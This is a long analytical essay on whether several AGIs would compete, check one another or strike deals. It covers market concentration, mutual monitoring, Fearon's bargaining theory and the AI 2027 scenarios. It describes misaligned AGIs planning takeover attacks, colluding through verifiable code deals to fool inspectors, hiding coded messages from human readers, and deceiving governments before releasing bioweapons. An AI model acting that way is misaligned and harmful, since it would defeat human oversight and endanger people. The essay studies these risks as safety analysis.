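States have since divided the internet to some extent. China blocks many foreign sites, and its people mostly use Chinese search engines and social networks. North Korea allows most of its population only a domestic network. In 2019 Russia passed a law meant to let it run its part of the internet separately if necessary. Heylighen expected such separations to become harder to maintain, but China has maintained one for decades while growing richer. Despite these political divisions, the underlying technical rules are still mostly the same everywhere.

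A more serious problem is that the internet has no goals of its own. It resembles a road network, which has no competitor in most countries even though the delivery companies that use it compete with one another. On the internet, Google and Microsoft compete for searches, criminals attack banks, and governments spy on one another. The first premise is true of the shared network, but the conclusion is about systems with goals. An AGI would be more like the companies and governments that use the internet, because it would have goals that others could obstruct.

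The second premise fits today's AI badly too. The leading AI models run in a few companies' data centres, and the internet carries their users' questions and answers. An AGI built this way would be one user of the internet among many. To absorb the whole internet, it would have to take control of other people's computers, including those that run competing AGIs, and so would have to win the contest that the argument was meant to rule out.

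### Several global brains on one internet

A recent version of the global brain idea does not assume that there would be only one. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses "hyperintelligent" to describe both superintelligence and today's chatbots, which greatly outdo people at some tasks and fail at others. In her account, one or more hyperintelligent systems will have a worldwide presence on the internet and work through leading apps and search engines. People will exchange information with these systems through their phones, or perhaps through brain implants, and will then be part of a global brain.

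Schneider's main example is an "Alphabet Global Brain" that grows out of Google's search engine, email, maps and other services. Alphabet, which owns Google, has good reason to connect its services closely and to make competitors' services less convenient to use alongside them. Microsoft and Amazon have the same incentive, and governments have security reasons to build integrated systems of their own. Schneider therefore allows for several global brains, and she says she is not claiming that the entire internet will become one intelligence.

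She also distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one, which forms and pursues its own goals. Several leashed-in brains would have their owners' conflicting aims. Autonomous ones could be harder to predict, because services from competing companies would interact in ways nobody had designed. Schneider thinks they might form alliances or warring factions, or merge into larger systems that no single company or government could control.

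Schneider's evidence for factions is thin. In one OpenAI experiment she cites, two teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects so that the other team could not use them. The game rewarded each team for beating the other, so it is weak evidence that AI services would form hostile groups without such a reward. Schneider is unsure whether a global brain already exists, partly because governments may have secret systems, but she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

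Global brains of this kind would be hard to count. One app could belong to several networks at once, and Schneider doubts that even specialists could always tell where one system ended and another began. Arbel and colleagues propose counting one agent for each coherent set of goals, which would still work in principle.

### Whether AI markets tip to one winner

Even if the internet is a poor model for an AGI, one AI company might still win almost all the customers, as happened with early computer networks. Heylighen explains that when distance adds little to the cost of a product, suppliers everywhere compete and fewer of them survive. Where size is an advantage, companies also merge, and in some markets, such as computer operating systems, a global monopoly may form. But he expected the number of organisations with different functions to grow as services become easier to buy in. A hospital,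 for example, can hire a cleaning company instead of employing its own cleaners. For AI, these trends would mean few makers of general models and many makers of specialised tools.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that general AI models will not end up with one supplier. They first set out the opposing case, chiefly from the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, the condition is:

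C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose one factory could make all the ping-pong balls the world wanted. A second factory would only duplicate the cost of the first. Competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the money spent on building their factory.

AI seems to have similar costs. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company with more users can spread the cost of training over more people. Those users also provide data, which can improve the model and so attract more users. A small early lead could grow too large for anyone to overcome.

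The case for a single winner is stronger if AI does much of the research on new AI, because sales of the best model could then pay for more computer chips to speed up that model's improvement.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small relative to the market. They suggest that a leading model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. A market of that size can pay for several such models. The comparison somewhat understates a new competitor's costs, which would also include research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies are losing money, but think this is probably because they are investing heavily in research and growth.

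Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. This figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib point out that others can now use the results.

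Followers also benefit because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes 1,000 times as much, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach 79% of the leader's performance. Goldstein and Salib conclude that companies behind the frontier can keep offering models about as good as the best ones of six months earlier, often for free.

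Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will produce a runaway lead. Each additional user's data improves a model by less than the last, and too much training on what users like can make it worse. In 2025, OpenAI found that one of its models had become too flattering. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of customers. User data could become important again if AI had to learn practical work from people, for instance by watching an electrician through a camera and giving instructions. They accept this possibility but see little evidence for it so far.

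The industry's record supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google looked like the natural monopolist in 2017. It had the money and the computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google later caught up, and all three companies, as well as xAI, have had a reasonable claim to the best model at some point. Prices have also fallen. During 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model, and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Customers also have different preferences, so one person may pay for Claude to write code and for ChatGPT to solve math problems.

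Even strong network effects do not always produce a lasting monopoly. Facebook has a huge user base, but TikTok, YouTube and X compete with it for attention. Facebook displaced MySpace, whose users left quickly once a better alternative appeared.

This is good evidence that several companies will have highly capable AI at about the same time, but weaker evidence that several AGIs would last. A follower six months behind can stop the leader from charging high prices, because customers can wait or accept a slightly worse product. But six months might be long enough for a rapidly improving AGI to disable its competitors, and a company could also keep its best system secret.

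AI companies also share suppliers that have far fewer competitors than the AI companies themselves. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for machines that print advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of chips for other companies. Goldstein and Salib agree that such markets are more concentrated than the market for AI models, though they are unsure how long this will remain true.

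Every AGI would therefore plausibly depend on one worldwide infrastructure, with common communication standards and perhaps even the same chips and data centres. But a bank's AGI and a thief's AGI could run in the same building and still work against each other. A single owner could try to prevent this by training every AGI to have the same goals, but the size of the shared network would not prevent it.

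## The view that several AGIs would check one another

Human societies restrain powerful people and organisations partly by giving them rivals. Companies report competitors that break the rules, opposing lawyers look for mistakes in each other's cases, and states ally against a neighbour that grows too strong. Some writers expect AGIs to restrain one another in similar ways, though this would require that several AGIs continue to exist.

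### Why several AGIs might last

Hanson set out the economic case for many AIs on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a 2014 reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Most tasks need several skills, and both brains and computers supply them through specialised parts, which he calls modules. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate much faster than everyone else, a single project would have to improve most of its modules by itself. Hanson thinks this is far too much work for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets.

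Improvements also spread, because a team that finds one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the result. A team that keeps everything secret gives up this income. Better software may well speed up the writing of more software, but the leading project gains little on the others if they speed up almost as much. Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might expect one blacksmith to forge an industry and threaten the town with it, but real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

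Hanson still expected rapid change. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again* (2023), he predicted a transition of about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he expected each AI business to stay small compared with the whole economy. To overtake everyone else, one business would have to keep its key discovery secret and manage the internal problems of a suddenly enormous organisation. Hanson says that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have begun with one innovation, but that large parts of the world grew together each time. The rise of humans fits this pattern poorly, as Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

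Events since 2014 support Hanson's view of how improvements spread more than his view of modules. He wrote that year that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference. The transformer has since made a very large difference, and a single transformer can translate, write programs and prove theorems. But Google published the design, and its competitors soon used it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a look back at the 2008 debate, adds that what one neural network has learned can be transferred to another fairly easily. If two image generators began as the same model, engineers can merge them by averaging their parameters.

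One reader of Hanson's 2014 post replied that some rapid changes come from using existing things differently. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade by moving cargo in standard metal boxes, without inventing new ships or ports. An AGI might likewise gain a lot from one new idea, without improving thousands of modules. But other shipping lines could copy McLean's boxes, so such an idea gives a lasting lead only if rivals cannot see or use it.

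In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers how quickly an AGI could improve itself. To pull far ahead of its rivals, it would have to double its ability in much less time than they need to catch up. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, whereas early writers assumed that an AGI would think at the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of operations a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months. If a follower is six months behind and each new generation takes four months, the leader can finish only one more generation before the follower reaches the leader's starting point.

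Each generation may also bring a smaller gain than the last, since each further improvement in a language model already takes far more computing power. If the returns on AI research by AIs diminish in the same way, self-improvement will slow unless its inputs grow very quickly. Those inputs include chips and electricity, which take months or years to obtain however fast an AGI thinks. Wu estimates that the best 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, drew more than 164,000 watts during a match, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

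Millidge leans towards a future with many AIs but is not confident, because one AGI might pull ahead by learning new skills as it works, as people do, without waiting months for a successor. It might also end the race early with a cyberattack that deletes other companies' models or plants small faults that spoil their training. Millidge thinks the slower routes to power would probably take too long in a close race. Elections come years apart, for example, and buying most of the world's chips would probably take more money than an AGI could earn in a few months. He concludes that someone who fears a single dominant AI has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close second place leaves the winner less time to take control.

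The number of AGIs would also depend on how hard they are to build. Wu suggests that if the method needs only a few basic principles, small teams or even individuals could build AGIs in secret, where the leader could not find and stop them. But AI could also make organisations larger. Firms leave decisions to local managers partly because much useful knowledge is hard to write down and send to head office. An AI that could record this knowledge and act on all of it would make central control more efficient, and a few very large innovators might then replace the many small ones in Hanson's economy.

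### Watching and reporting

David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, thinks that if people can't tell what an AGI is doing, other AGIs could tell them. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that lie or cheat, so people should reward AIs for informing on one another, perhaps with extra memory, processing power or physical resources. He compares this to a lawsuit, where each side's lawyer has the skill and a reason to expose the other's tricks. People would not have to list every forbidden act in advance, and the system might keep working after AIs became too clever for human inspectors.

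AGIs could check one another only if they were separate individuals. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin proposes many distinct AIs of roughly equal strength, and complains that almost everyone instead pictures AI as a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere or a single all-powerful machine. Each AI would have a registered name and an identifying core, which he calls a "Soul Kernel", in one particular piece of hardware. It could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rivals could contact the core to verify its identity, and could refuse to do business with it if verification failed. Weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them.

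Brin deliberately leaves open who would judge the accusations. This is a serious gap, because an AGI could earn the reward for a true report by telling a convincing lie. If a bank's AGI and a thief's AGI each accused the other of fraud, inspectors who could not understand either one's work would struggle to decide which to believe. They would still know that something was wrong, which they might not have learned from a single AGI reporting on itself.

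A developer could use the same idea on a smaller scale. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes setting some AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, in the hope that the combination would be safe even if no single system was. The developer would settle disputes, so this version avoids Brin's problem as long as the developer can judge the results.

Having many developers could also help people find faults in AI systems. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that a single organisation typically spends less on searching for weaknesses than a whole ecosystem does. Users have repeatedly found problems in released models that the developers' testers missed. A deceptive AI would have fewer inspectors to fool if only one organisation controlled it.

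### Law and property that rivals share

AGIs could also restrain one another through laws they all relied on. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), Hanson argues that people choosing a foreign country to retire to would look for low prices and safety from theft, and would pay little attention to how its citizens answered surveys about their values. He thinks people should choose future AIs in the same way. If very capable AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property, people who no longer ran the world could still live comfortably on their savings.

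In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson explains why AIs might keep such a law. Working adults could in principle kill all retirees and take their possessions, but he thinks fear of punishment and disapproval holds them back more than kindness does. A group that seized other people's property would also show that seizure can succeed, and might become the next victim. An AGI with valuable property would have the same reason not to seize the property of others.

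Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Duettmann apply this reasoning to a whole society of people and AIs in their book *Gaming the Future*, which Duettmann revised in 2024. They hope to extend the contracts, property rights and other institutions that already let people with different aims cooperate. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter published by the Foresight Institute, argues that an AGI that is only a small part of the economy benefits from everyone else's work, and so has an interest in upholding the rules that make the exchange possible.

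Their model is the United States Constitution. James Madison, one of its main designers, assumed that officials would not be angels. The Constitution therefore gives each official only limited power and sets institutions with conflicting aims against one another. This makes government slower, but they think avoiding tyranny is worth the delay. They want to limit each AGI's power in the same way, instead of relying on anyone to give it perfect goals.

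*Welcome New Players* uses the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that an AGI could gain from trading with people even if it did everything better than they did. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can either write 100 programs or inspect 100 solar panels, while a person can write one program or inspect ten panels. The AGI gives up one program for each panel it inspects, while the person gives up only a tenth of a program. If the person inspects panels for the AGI in exchange for half a program per panel, both are better off than if they had worked alone.

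But this shows only that some trade can benefit both sides, not that the person will earn enough to live on or that the AGI will prefer trade to theft. If the AGI could take the land and electricity that keep the person alive and use them to run another copy of itself, it would gain 100 inspections an hour instead of ten. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but humans don't hire them, and humans have cleared much of the forest where orangutans live.

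Current law gives AIs little reason to respect property, because they can't own any. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that this will probably trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best strategy is to disempower the other permanently, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. As a remedy, Salib proposed on the podcast AXRP (2025) that AIs be given the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AGI with these rights would have something to lose from a war.

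### Alliances against the strongest

Suppose four AGIs have strengths of 35, 25, 20 and 20. The strongest can defeat any one of the others, but it loses to an alliance of any two. Millidge expects AGIs to form such alliances, and compares them to players of strategy games such as Civilization. A player with more land can support more cities and soldiers, and so can conquer still more land. This usually leads to an easy victory against the computer, but human opponents notice and ally against the leader. After many rounds of diplomacy, the players tend to settle into two alliances of almost equal strength.

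Millidge thinks this kind of politics became the main obstacle to conquest in Europe around the 17th and 18th centuries, once states were organised enough to hold huge empires together. AGIs might form alliances faster than those states did, because they could communicate almost instantly. But Millidge's comparison assumes that no player grows too fast for the others to respond, and that the players want power relative to one another. AGIs with other aims might prefer to divide resources by agreement.

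People could gain from such alliances even if they were much weaker than any AGI. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* pointed out that people who couldn't defeat a superintelligence alone might still decide a conflict between two evenly matched ones. Each side would have a reason to seek their support. For the period before AIs are that powerful, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, so that nobody could seize power by controlling one company's systems. It also recommends oversight by several branches of government, and enough openness for outsiders to notice new dangers.

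### The battle royale argument

Another argument for optimism assumes much more hostile AGIs, each of which wants to use the whole world for its own purpose, such as making paperclips or pencils. Each would be a deadly threat to people and to every other AGI. Even a new version of the same program could be a threat. If an update changed the goal from red paperclips to blue ones, the old version would lose everything when the new version replaced it. The AGIs would be in a fight that only one could survive.

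An AGI in this position can't wait for a perfect plan. It becomes better prepared every year, but it also faces more competitors. If P is the chance that its attack on humanity would succeed and N is the number of equally strong AGIs that would then fight over the world, its chance of final victory is roughly:

chance of victory = P ÷ N

Suppose there is one AGI at first and P starts at 1%. If P doubles every year while N grows by 50%, the AGI does best to wait. After about six and a half years, P reaches 100% and the chance of victory peaks at about 7%. If P instead grows by 50% a year while N doubles, the chance of victory falls from 1% to 0.75% after a year and keeps falling. The AGI's best choice is then to attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. The weakest and slowest-growing AGIs would therefore attack first.

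In this second case, people would see many failed attacks before any AGI was strong enough to succeed. They might catch an AGI trying to poison its developers or copy itself out of a data centre, and could improve their defences after each attempt. AGIs would also have reasons to reveal one another's plans, to win people's trust and to remove competitors. If one came close to victory, the rest might help people stop it.

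But a hasty attack could still kill many people, even if it failed. P is the chance of taking over the world, which is much harder than killing large numbers of people. An AGI with a 1% chance of taking over might have a far better chance of releasing a dangerous virus. Suppose that 20 AGIs each make one attempt, with a 10% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of taking over. If the attempts are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one kills a million people and an 18% chance that at least one takes over. An AGI could even arrange for a competitor to carry out an attack that killed a few thousand people, so that frightened governments would stop anyone from building more AGIs.

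The argument is least reassuring when AGIs improve quickly. In the first case above, the AGI stays quiet for years and attacks when it is almost certain to defeat humanity. Rivals make it attack sooner than it otherwise would, but people still get no warning and do not survive to benefit when the AGIs fight one another.

The model also leaves out what an AGI would lose if its attack failed. Many AGIs might never attack because they could already get much of what they want through ordinary work, which would be better for people than a series of warnings. The model applies best to an AGI whose developer is about to replace it, since that AGI loses everything by waiting.

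Rivalry could also make AGIs attack one another too early. In the following example, two AGIs can either wait or attack, and each cell gives the percentage chance that A and then B will finally win:

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

A does better by attacking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They therefore attack each other, and each has a 20% chance instead of the 50% they would have had if both had waited. But a surprise attack on an AGI that is waiting only raises the attacker's chance from 50% to 51%. If better security cut that 51% to 45%, neither AGI would gain by attacking while the other waited, and peace could last as long as each expected the other to keep it.

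*Welcome New Players* warns that states that fear a rival's AI might also strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, even if the AI they fear is impossible to build.

### When mutual checking would work

AGIs could check one another only if the weaker ones, acting together, could defeat the strongest before it defeated them one by one. *Welcome New Players* acknowledges that its whole approach could fail if one member grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined. Human politics has some protection against this because an ambitious person needs the help of many others, who can refuse. An AGI can copy itself instead, so its power could grow as fast as it could acquire computer chips.

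Comparable power among AGIs also protects people only if defence is not much harder than attack. Societies survive having some criminals because the police and other citizens can usually stop them. Millidge expects a world of many AIs to control a few dangerous ones in the same way if attack and defence are roughly balanced. If one AGI could build a weapon that killed billions, and the others could punish it only afterwards, even a large majority of peaceful AGIs would not protect people.

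Better security could shift this balance. Duettmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each part of a computer only the access it needs. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps the parts separate, so an attacker who takes over one part does not automatically control the rest. It protected self-driving machines from expert hackers in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Such proofs hold however clever the attacker is, but they cover only the software and do not cover threats such as a bribed employee or a bomb.

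Rival AGIs also can't ally against an AGI they don't know about, or report a plan they don't recognise. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news. When someone asked about investing in the company, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. The remark meant little to human readers, but a second AI understood the warning and changed its investment advice. Other AIs may therefore be best at understanding such messages, but this helps people only if one of those AIs reports them.

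An AGI is unlikely to report a crime that serves its own goals, so the AGIs' goals also have to be independent. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a variety of designs and minds under fair competition. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to *Gaming the Future*, Bayesian Investor notes that the American system of checks depends on politicians' limited ability to collude, and expects AIs to be much better at cooperating with one another. The AGIs may also make similar mistakes, and a thousand AIs with the same blind spot provide little more protection than one.

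The AI researcher Eric Drexler has suggested ways to keep AI systems independent. Developers could ask several different systems to propose answers and have others criticise them. They could also erase each system's memory between tasks and give it only the information it needs. Bayesian Investor thinks these measures are affordable but that a typical software developer would not bother with them. Bayesian Investor estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's approach would allow enough time to find a more stable solution.

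Finally, the AGIs would need a reason to protect people as well as one another. They could respect one another's property and still take everything people owned. In the 19th century, American courts enforced contracts between slave owners while treating enslaved people as property. Hanson's example of the retired doesn't supply such a reason. An attack on the retired would threaten workers' own future, because workers expect to grow old, but an AGI wouldn't expect to become human. If AGIs clearly distinguished themselves from people, they could seize human property without fearing for their own.

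People might keep their place in the system by owning things the AGIs needed, such as power stations and chip factories, or because some powerful AGIs cared about them. Otherwise, the AGIs might treat people in whatever way suited the AGIs. Bayesian Investor compares this to the position of cats, which are quite good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also have cats neutered, vets and owners cooperate to make this easier, and cats have no say in the decision.

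Some dangers would not involve breaking any rule. Every computer gives off heat, and a large enough population of AIs could make the Earth too hot for people. AGIs that reliably stopped one another from stealing and killing might see no reason to prevent this, because each would only be running its own machines.

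## The view that several AGIs would make a deal and act as one

AGIs with different goals can check one another only as long as they remain opponents. If they could settle their differences by agreement, each would probably get more from sharing the world than from fighting over it. People could then no longer count on one AGI to expose another, and the group might behave much like a single AGI.

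Yudkowsky made this argument briefly in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He thought that 20 superintelligences with different goals, in the same world as humanity, would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people. He argued that superintelligences could make reliable agreements by studying one another's code, and that people could not join in because they can't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code will do.

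He also objected to plans that set one AGI to check another. A developer might have one AGI design microscopic machines and another inspect the designs. The designer might secretly want to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs. An inspector able to verify that commitment would have a good reason to approve a design that was deadly to people. The designer could even hide the offer in the design, as code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. A superhuman inspector could find the offer even though a human reader would miss it.

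A simple program shows how reading code can replace trust. The program cooperates if the other side's code is identical to its own, and refuses otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither owner can gain by altering a copy to cheat, because the other copy will then refuse. AGIs with different designs would need a more flexible rule, and each would have to predict the behaviour of something as complicated as itself. Yudkowsky accepts that human-level minds could not do this, so his argument may not apply to the earliest AGIs.

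### Why fighting is wasteful

A deal would be attractive because war destroys things that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this makes every war between rational opponents puzzling. Both know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so both should prefer an agreement that avoids them.

Suppose that two AGIs, A and B, contest 100 units of resources. A has a 60% chance of winning a war and B has a 40% chance. The winner would take everything that was left, but the war would destroy 20 units. On average, they can expect:

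A: 0.6 × 80 = 48 units

B: 0.4 × 80 = 32 units

Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war. If they evenly split the 20 units they save by avoiding war, A gets 58 and B gets 42.

Fearon shows that such a range exists under quite general conditions. If p is A's chance of winning, and c(A) and c(B) are what each side expects the war to cost it, both will prefer peace if A's share x satisfies:

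p − c(A) < x < p + c(B)

In the example, A's expected cost is 12% of the total and B's is 8%, which gives the same range of 48 to 68.

The result assumes that the two sides can divide the stake in any proportion and that neither likes to gamble. An AGI that valued every additional unit equally would fit the second assumption. But if A needed at least 70 units for a project, a share of 58 would be useless to it, and it would prefer a 60% chance of winning 80.

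The shares of 58 and 42 add up to 100, so people who are not party to the deal get nothing. They would get something only if they could affect the outcome. For example, if people could destroy five of the units, the AGIs would gain by giving them anything less than five to refrain, unless disarming them would use up fewer units.

### Merging two goals into one

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggests that AIs could merge rather than just divide resources. He compares them to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but it makes it harder to keep managers and employees working for the owners' benefit. Two AIs could avoid the problems of both trading and merging by building a third AI that pursued a combination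 of their goals and giving it everything they owned and knew.

A utility function is a formula that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. The successor would maximise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions:

U = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, would depend on the strength of each side's bargaining position. Suppose A wants to calculate digits of pi, B wants to make cars, and both value resources in proportion to the square root of the amount. A successor with w = 0.54 would use about 58 units for pi and 42 for cars, the same division as in the bargain above.

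The formula doesn't always produce a compromise. If each extra unit were worth as much to each AI as the one before, the successor would spend all 100 units on pi for any weight above one half. It might also neglect cars if they turned out to be much harder to make than either AI had expected. B could foresee this and insist on a fixed share of the resources instead. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that AIs that disagreed about facts would in effect bet their shares of the merged goal, so influence would shift over time to whichever had predicted better.

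Dai thought a merger would be easier to verify than a promise. One AI would struggle to find out what code another was running, but both could inspect their successor as they built it. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. AIs that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, while a trusted third party checked that they had. This process might stop once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

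Dai later drew out two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. One is that AIs that had merged their goals would have no disputes with each other, so they would not need to maintain the law that Hanson hoped would both keep the peace among them and protect people's property.

AGIs making such a deal might also exclude corrigible AGIs, meaning those that let people shut them down or change them. An AGI that accepted no such control would have little reason to merge into a successor that another AGI's owners could switch off. If excluded, corrigible AGIs would miss the benefits of cooperation and find it harder to compete.

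Readers of Dai's post objected that a trained neural network may have no utility function that anyone could extract and average. Its goals may be spread through the same parameters as its knowledge and skills. Averaging two models' parameters, as engineers do with some image generators, doesn't produce a chosen compromise between their goals. A defender can reply that merging is only one way to cooperate. AI developers can try many more kinds of minds than evolution did, and some will probably cooperate much better than people do.

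It is less clear whether competition would favour such minds. In nature, an animal that benefits from cooperation without contributing often does better than one that contributes, so cooperation spreads only where something makes it mutual.

Dai's sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes a simpler way for AGIs to act as one, which doesn't require explicit utility functions. Copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same person, could run a far larger part of the economy than any company does now. That would leave fewer independent parties that need to reach a deal.

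### Why bargains fail

People also lose by fighting, yet they have fought many wars. Fearon gives three reasons why rational opponents might fail to reach a bargain: they have private information and a motive to lie about it, they can't commit to keeping an agreement, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

Private information matters because it can lead both sides to overestimate their chances. If A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A expects 72 units from a war and B expects 56, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced that its forces were good. True warnings can fail for the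 same reason. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary dismissed this sort of talk as "blustering".

An AGI could make its statements more believable by letting a rival read its code, but this might also show the rival where to attack. The two could try to avoid this by building a program that read both sides' secrets, reported only the odds and then erased itself. But even a perfect reading of an AGI's code would not reveal a data centre or weapons factory it had hidden.

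It is harder to commit to a deal when the balance of power is changing. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units, and that a war would destroy 20 of them. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but both sides expect B to have a 90% chance in a year. A can expect 48 units from fighting now, so it would accept a deal for 58 if it could be sure of keeping them. In a year, however, B could expect 72 units from a war and would not let A keep more than 28. A therefore attacks now, although a lasting agreement would have been better for both.

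The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several apparently different kinds of war: attacks on a rising rival, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and fights over territory that would strengthen whoever held it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's reasons to states, also considers commitment problems the greater danger. Self-improving AGIs could gain on one another much faster than states do, which would make commitment problems worse.

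Reading each other's code could help AGIs with commitment more than with private information. An AGI might show that it was built to honour an agreement even after it became the stronger party. But the promise would have to survive every later change the AGI made to itself and bind any copies it had hidden. An AGI that broke an agreement might also be harder to punish than a person, because it can run on computers anywhere, while a person has a body that the police can find.

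Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing reason for war. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would become king of Spain, and only one prince could take the throne. But the loser of such a dispute can be compensated with money or land, or the two sides can draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. AGIs could divide energy, land and even galaxies quite finely. Control of the world looks harder to divide, although two AGIs could give it to a merged successor that pursued both their goals. This would not satisfy AGIs that each wanted to be in charge personally.

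AGIs would need reliable commitments even to settle an indivisible dispute by lottery, because the loser could otherwise ignore the result. In an example from the discussion of Dai's post, country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gave A the same chance of victory. But if A lost the roll and nothing bound it to the result, it could invade anyway, which would raise B's chance of losing from 90% to 99%.

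### The deal in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, shows how two AIs might solve the commitment problem. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5. A Chinese company, DeepCent, has a misaligned AI, DeepCent-2. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against people.

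The two AIs look like bitter rivals to their governments. Each warns its own side that the other country is building terrible new weapons, and so gains control of factories and armed forces. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Its official goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons.

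The replacement happens step by step, so neither AI has to trust the other. If one breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own country's computers that already run Consensus-1, as well as all of its opponent's. Either side could hide some data centres at the start, but Consensus-1 would search for them once it ran most of that country's computers. This offers an answer to Dai's question about who could check the last two groups, because Consensus-1 becomes the third party.

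*AI 2027 Response* finds the cooperation implausible because the two AIs are so unequal and would have trouble negotiating. Inequality alone would not prevent a deal. If A had a 95% chance of winning in the earlier example, war would be worth 76 units to A and four to B, so both would still do better with a division of 86 and 14. But a large difference in ability makes it hard for the weaker AI to verify that a successor is fair. Agent-5 might hide a flaw in Consensus-1 that DeepCent-2 wasn't clever enough to find. Agent-5 might also prefer to wait if it expected its lead to grow until it could win with few losses.

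The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it and joins forces with Deep-1, the AI that runs much of DeepCent's work. They combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs in one operation. Neither can seize power alone, so both benefit from continuing to cooperate and need no special proof of each other's intentions.

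The pair later estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They threaten to use conventional and biological weapons unless Elara-3, an aligned American AI, makes a deal with them. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths and dislikes the risk of losing everything. Under the deal, the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and people keep Earth and the remaining quarter. Caring about people's lives weakens Elara-3's position in this negotiation, because its opponents can threaten those lives without risking anything they value themselves.

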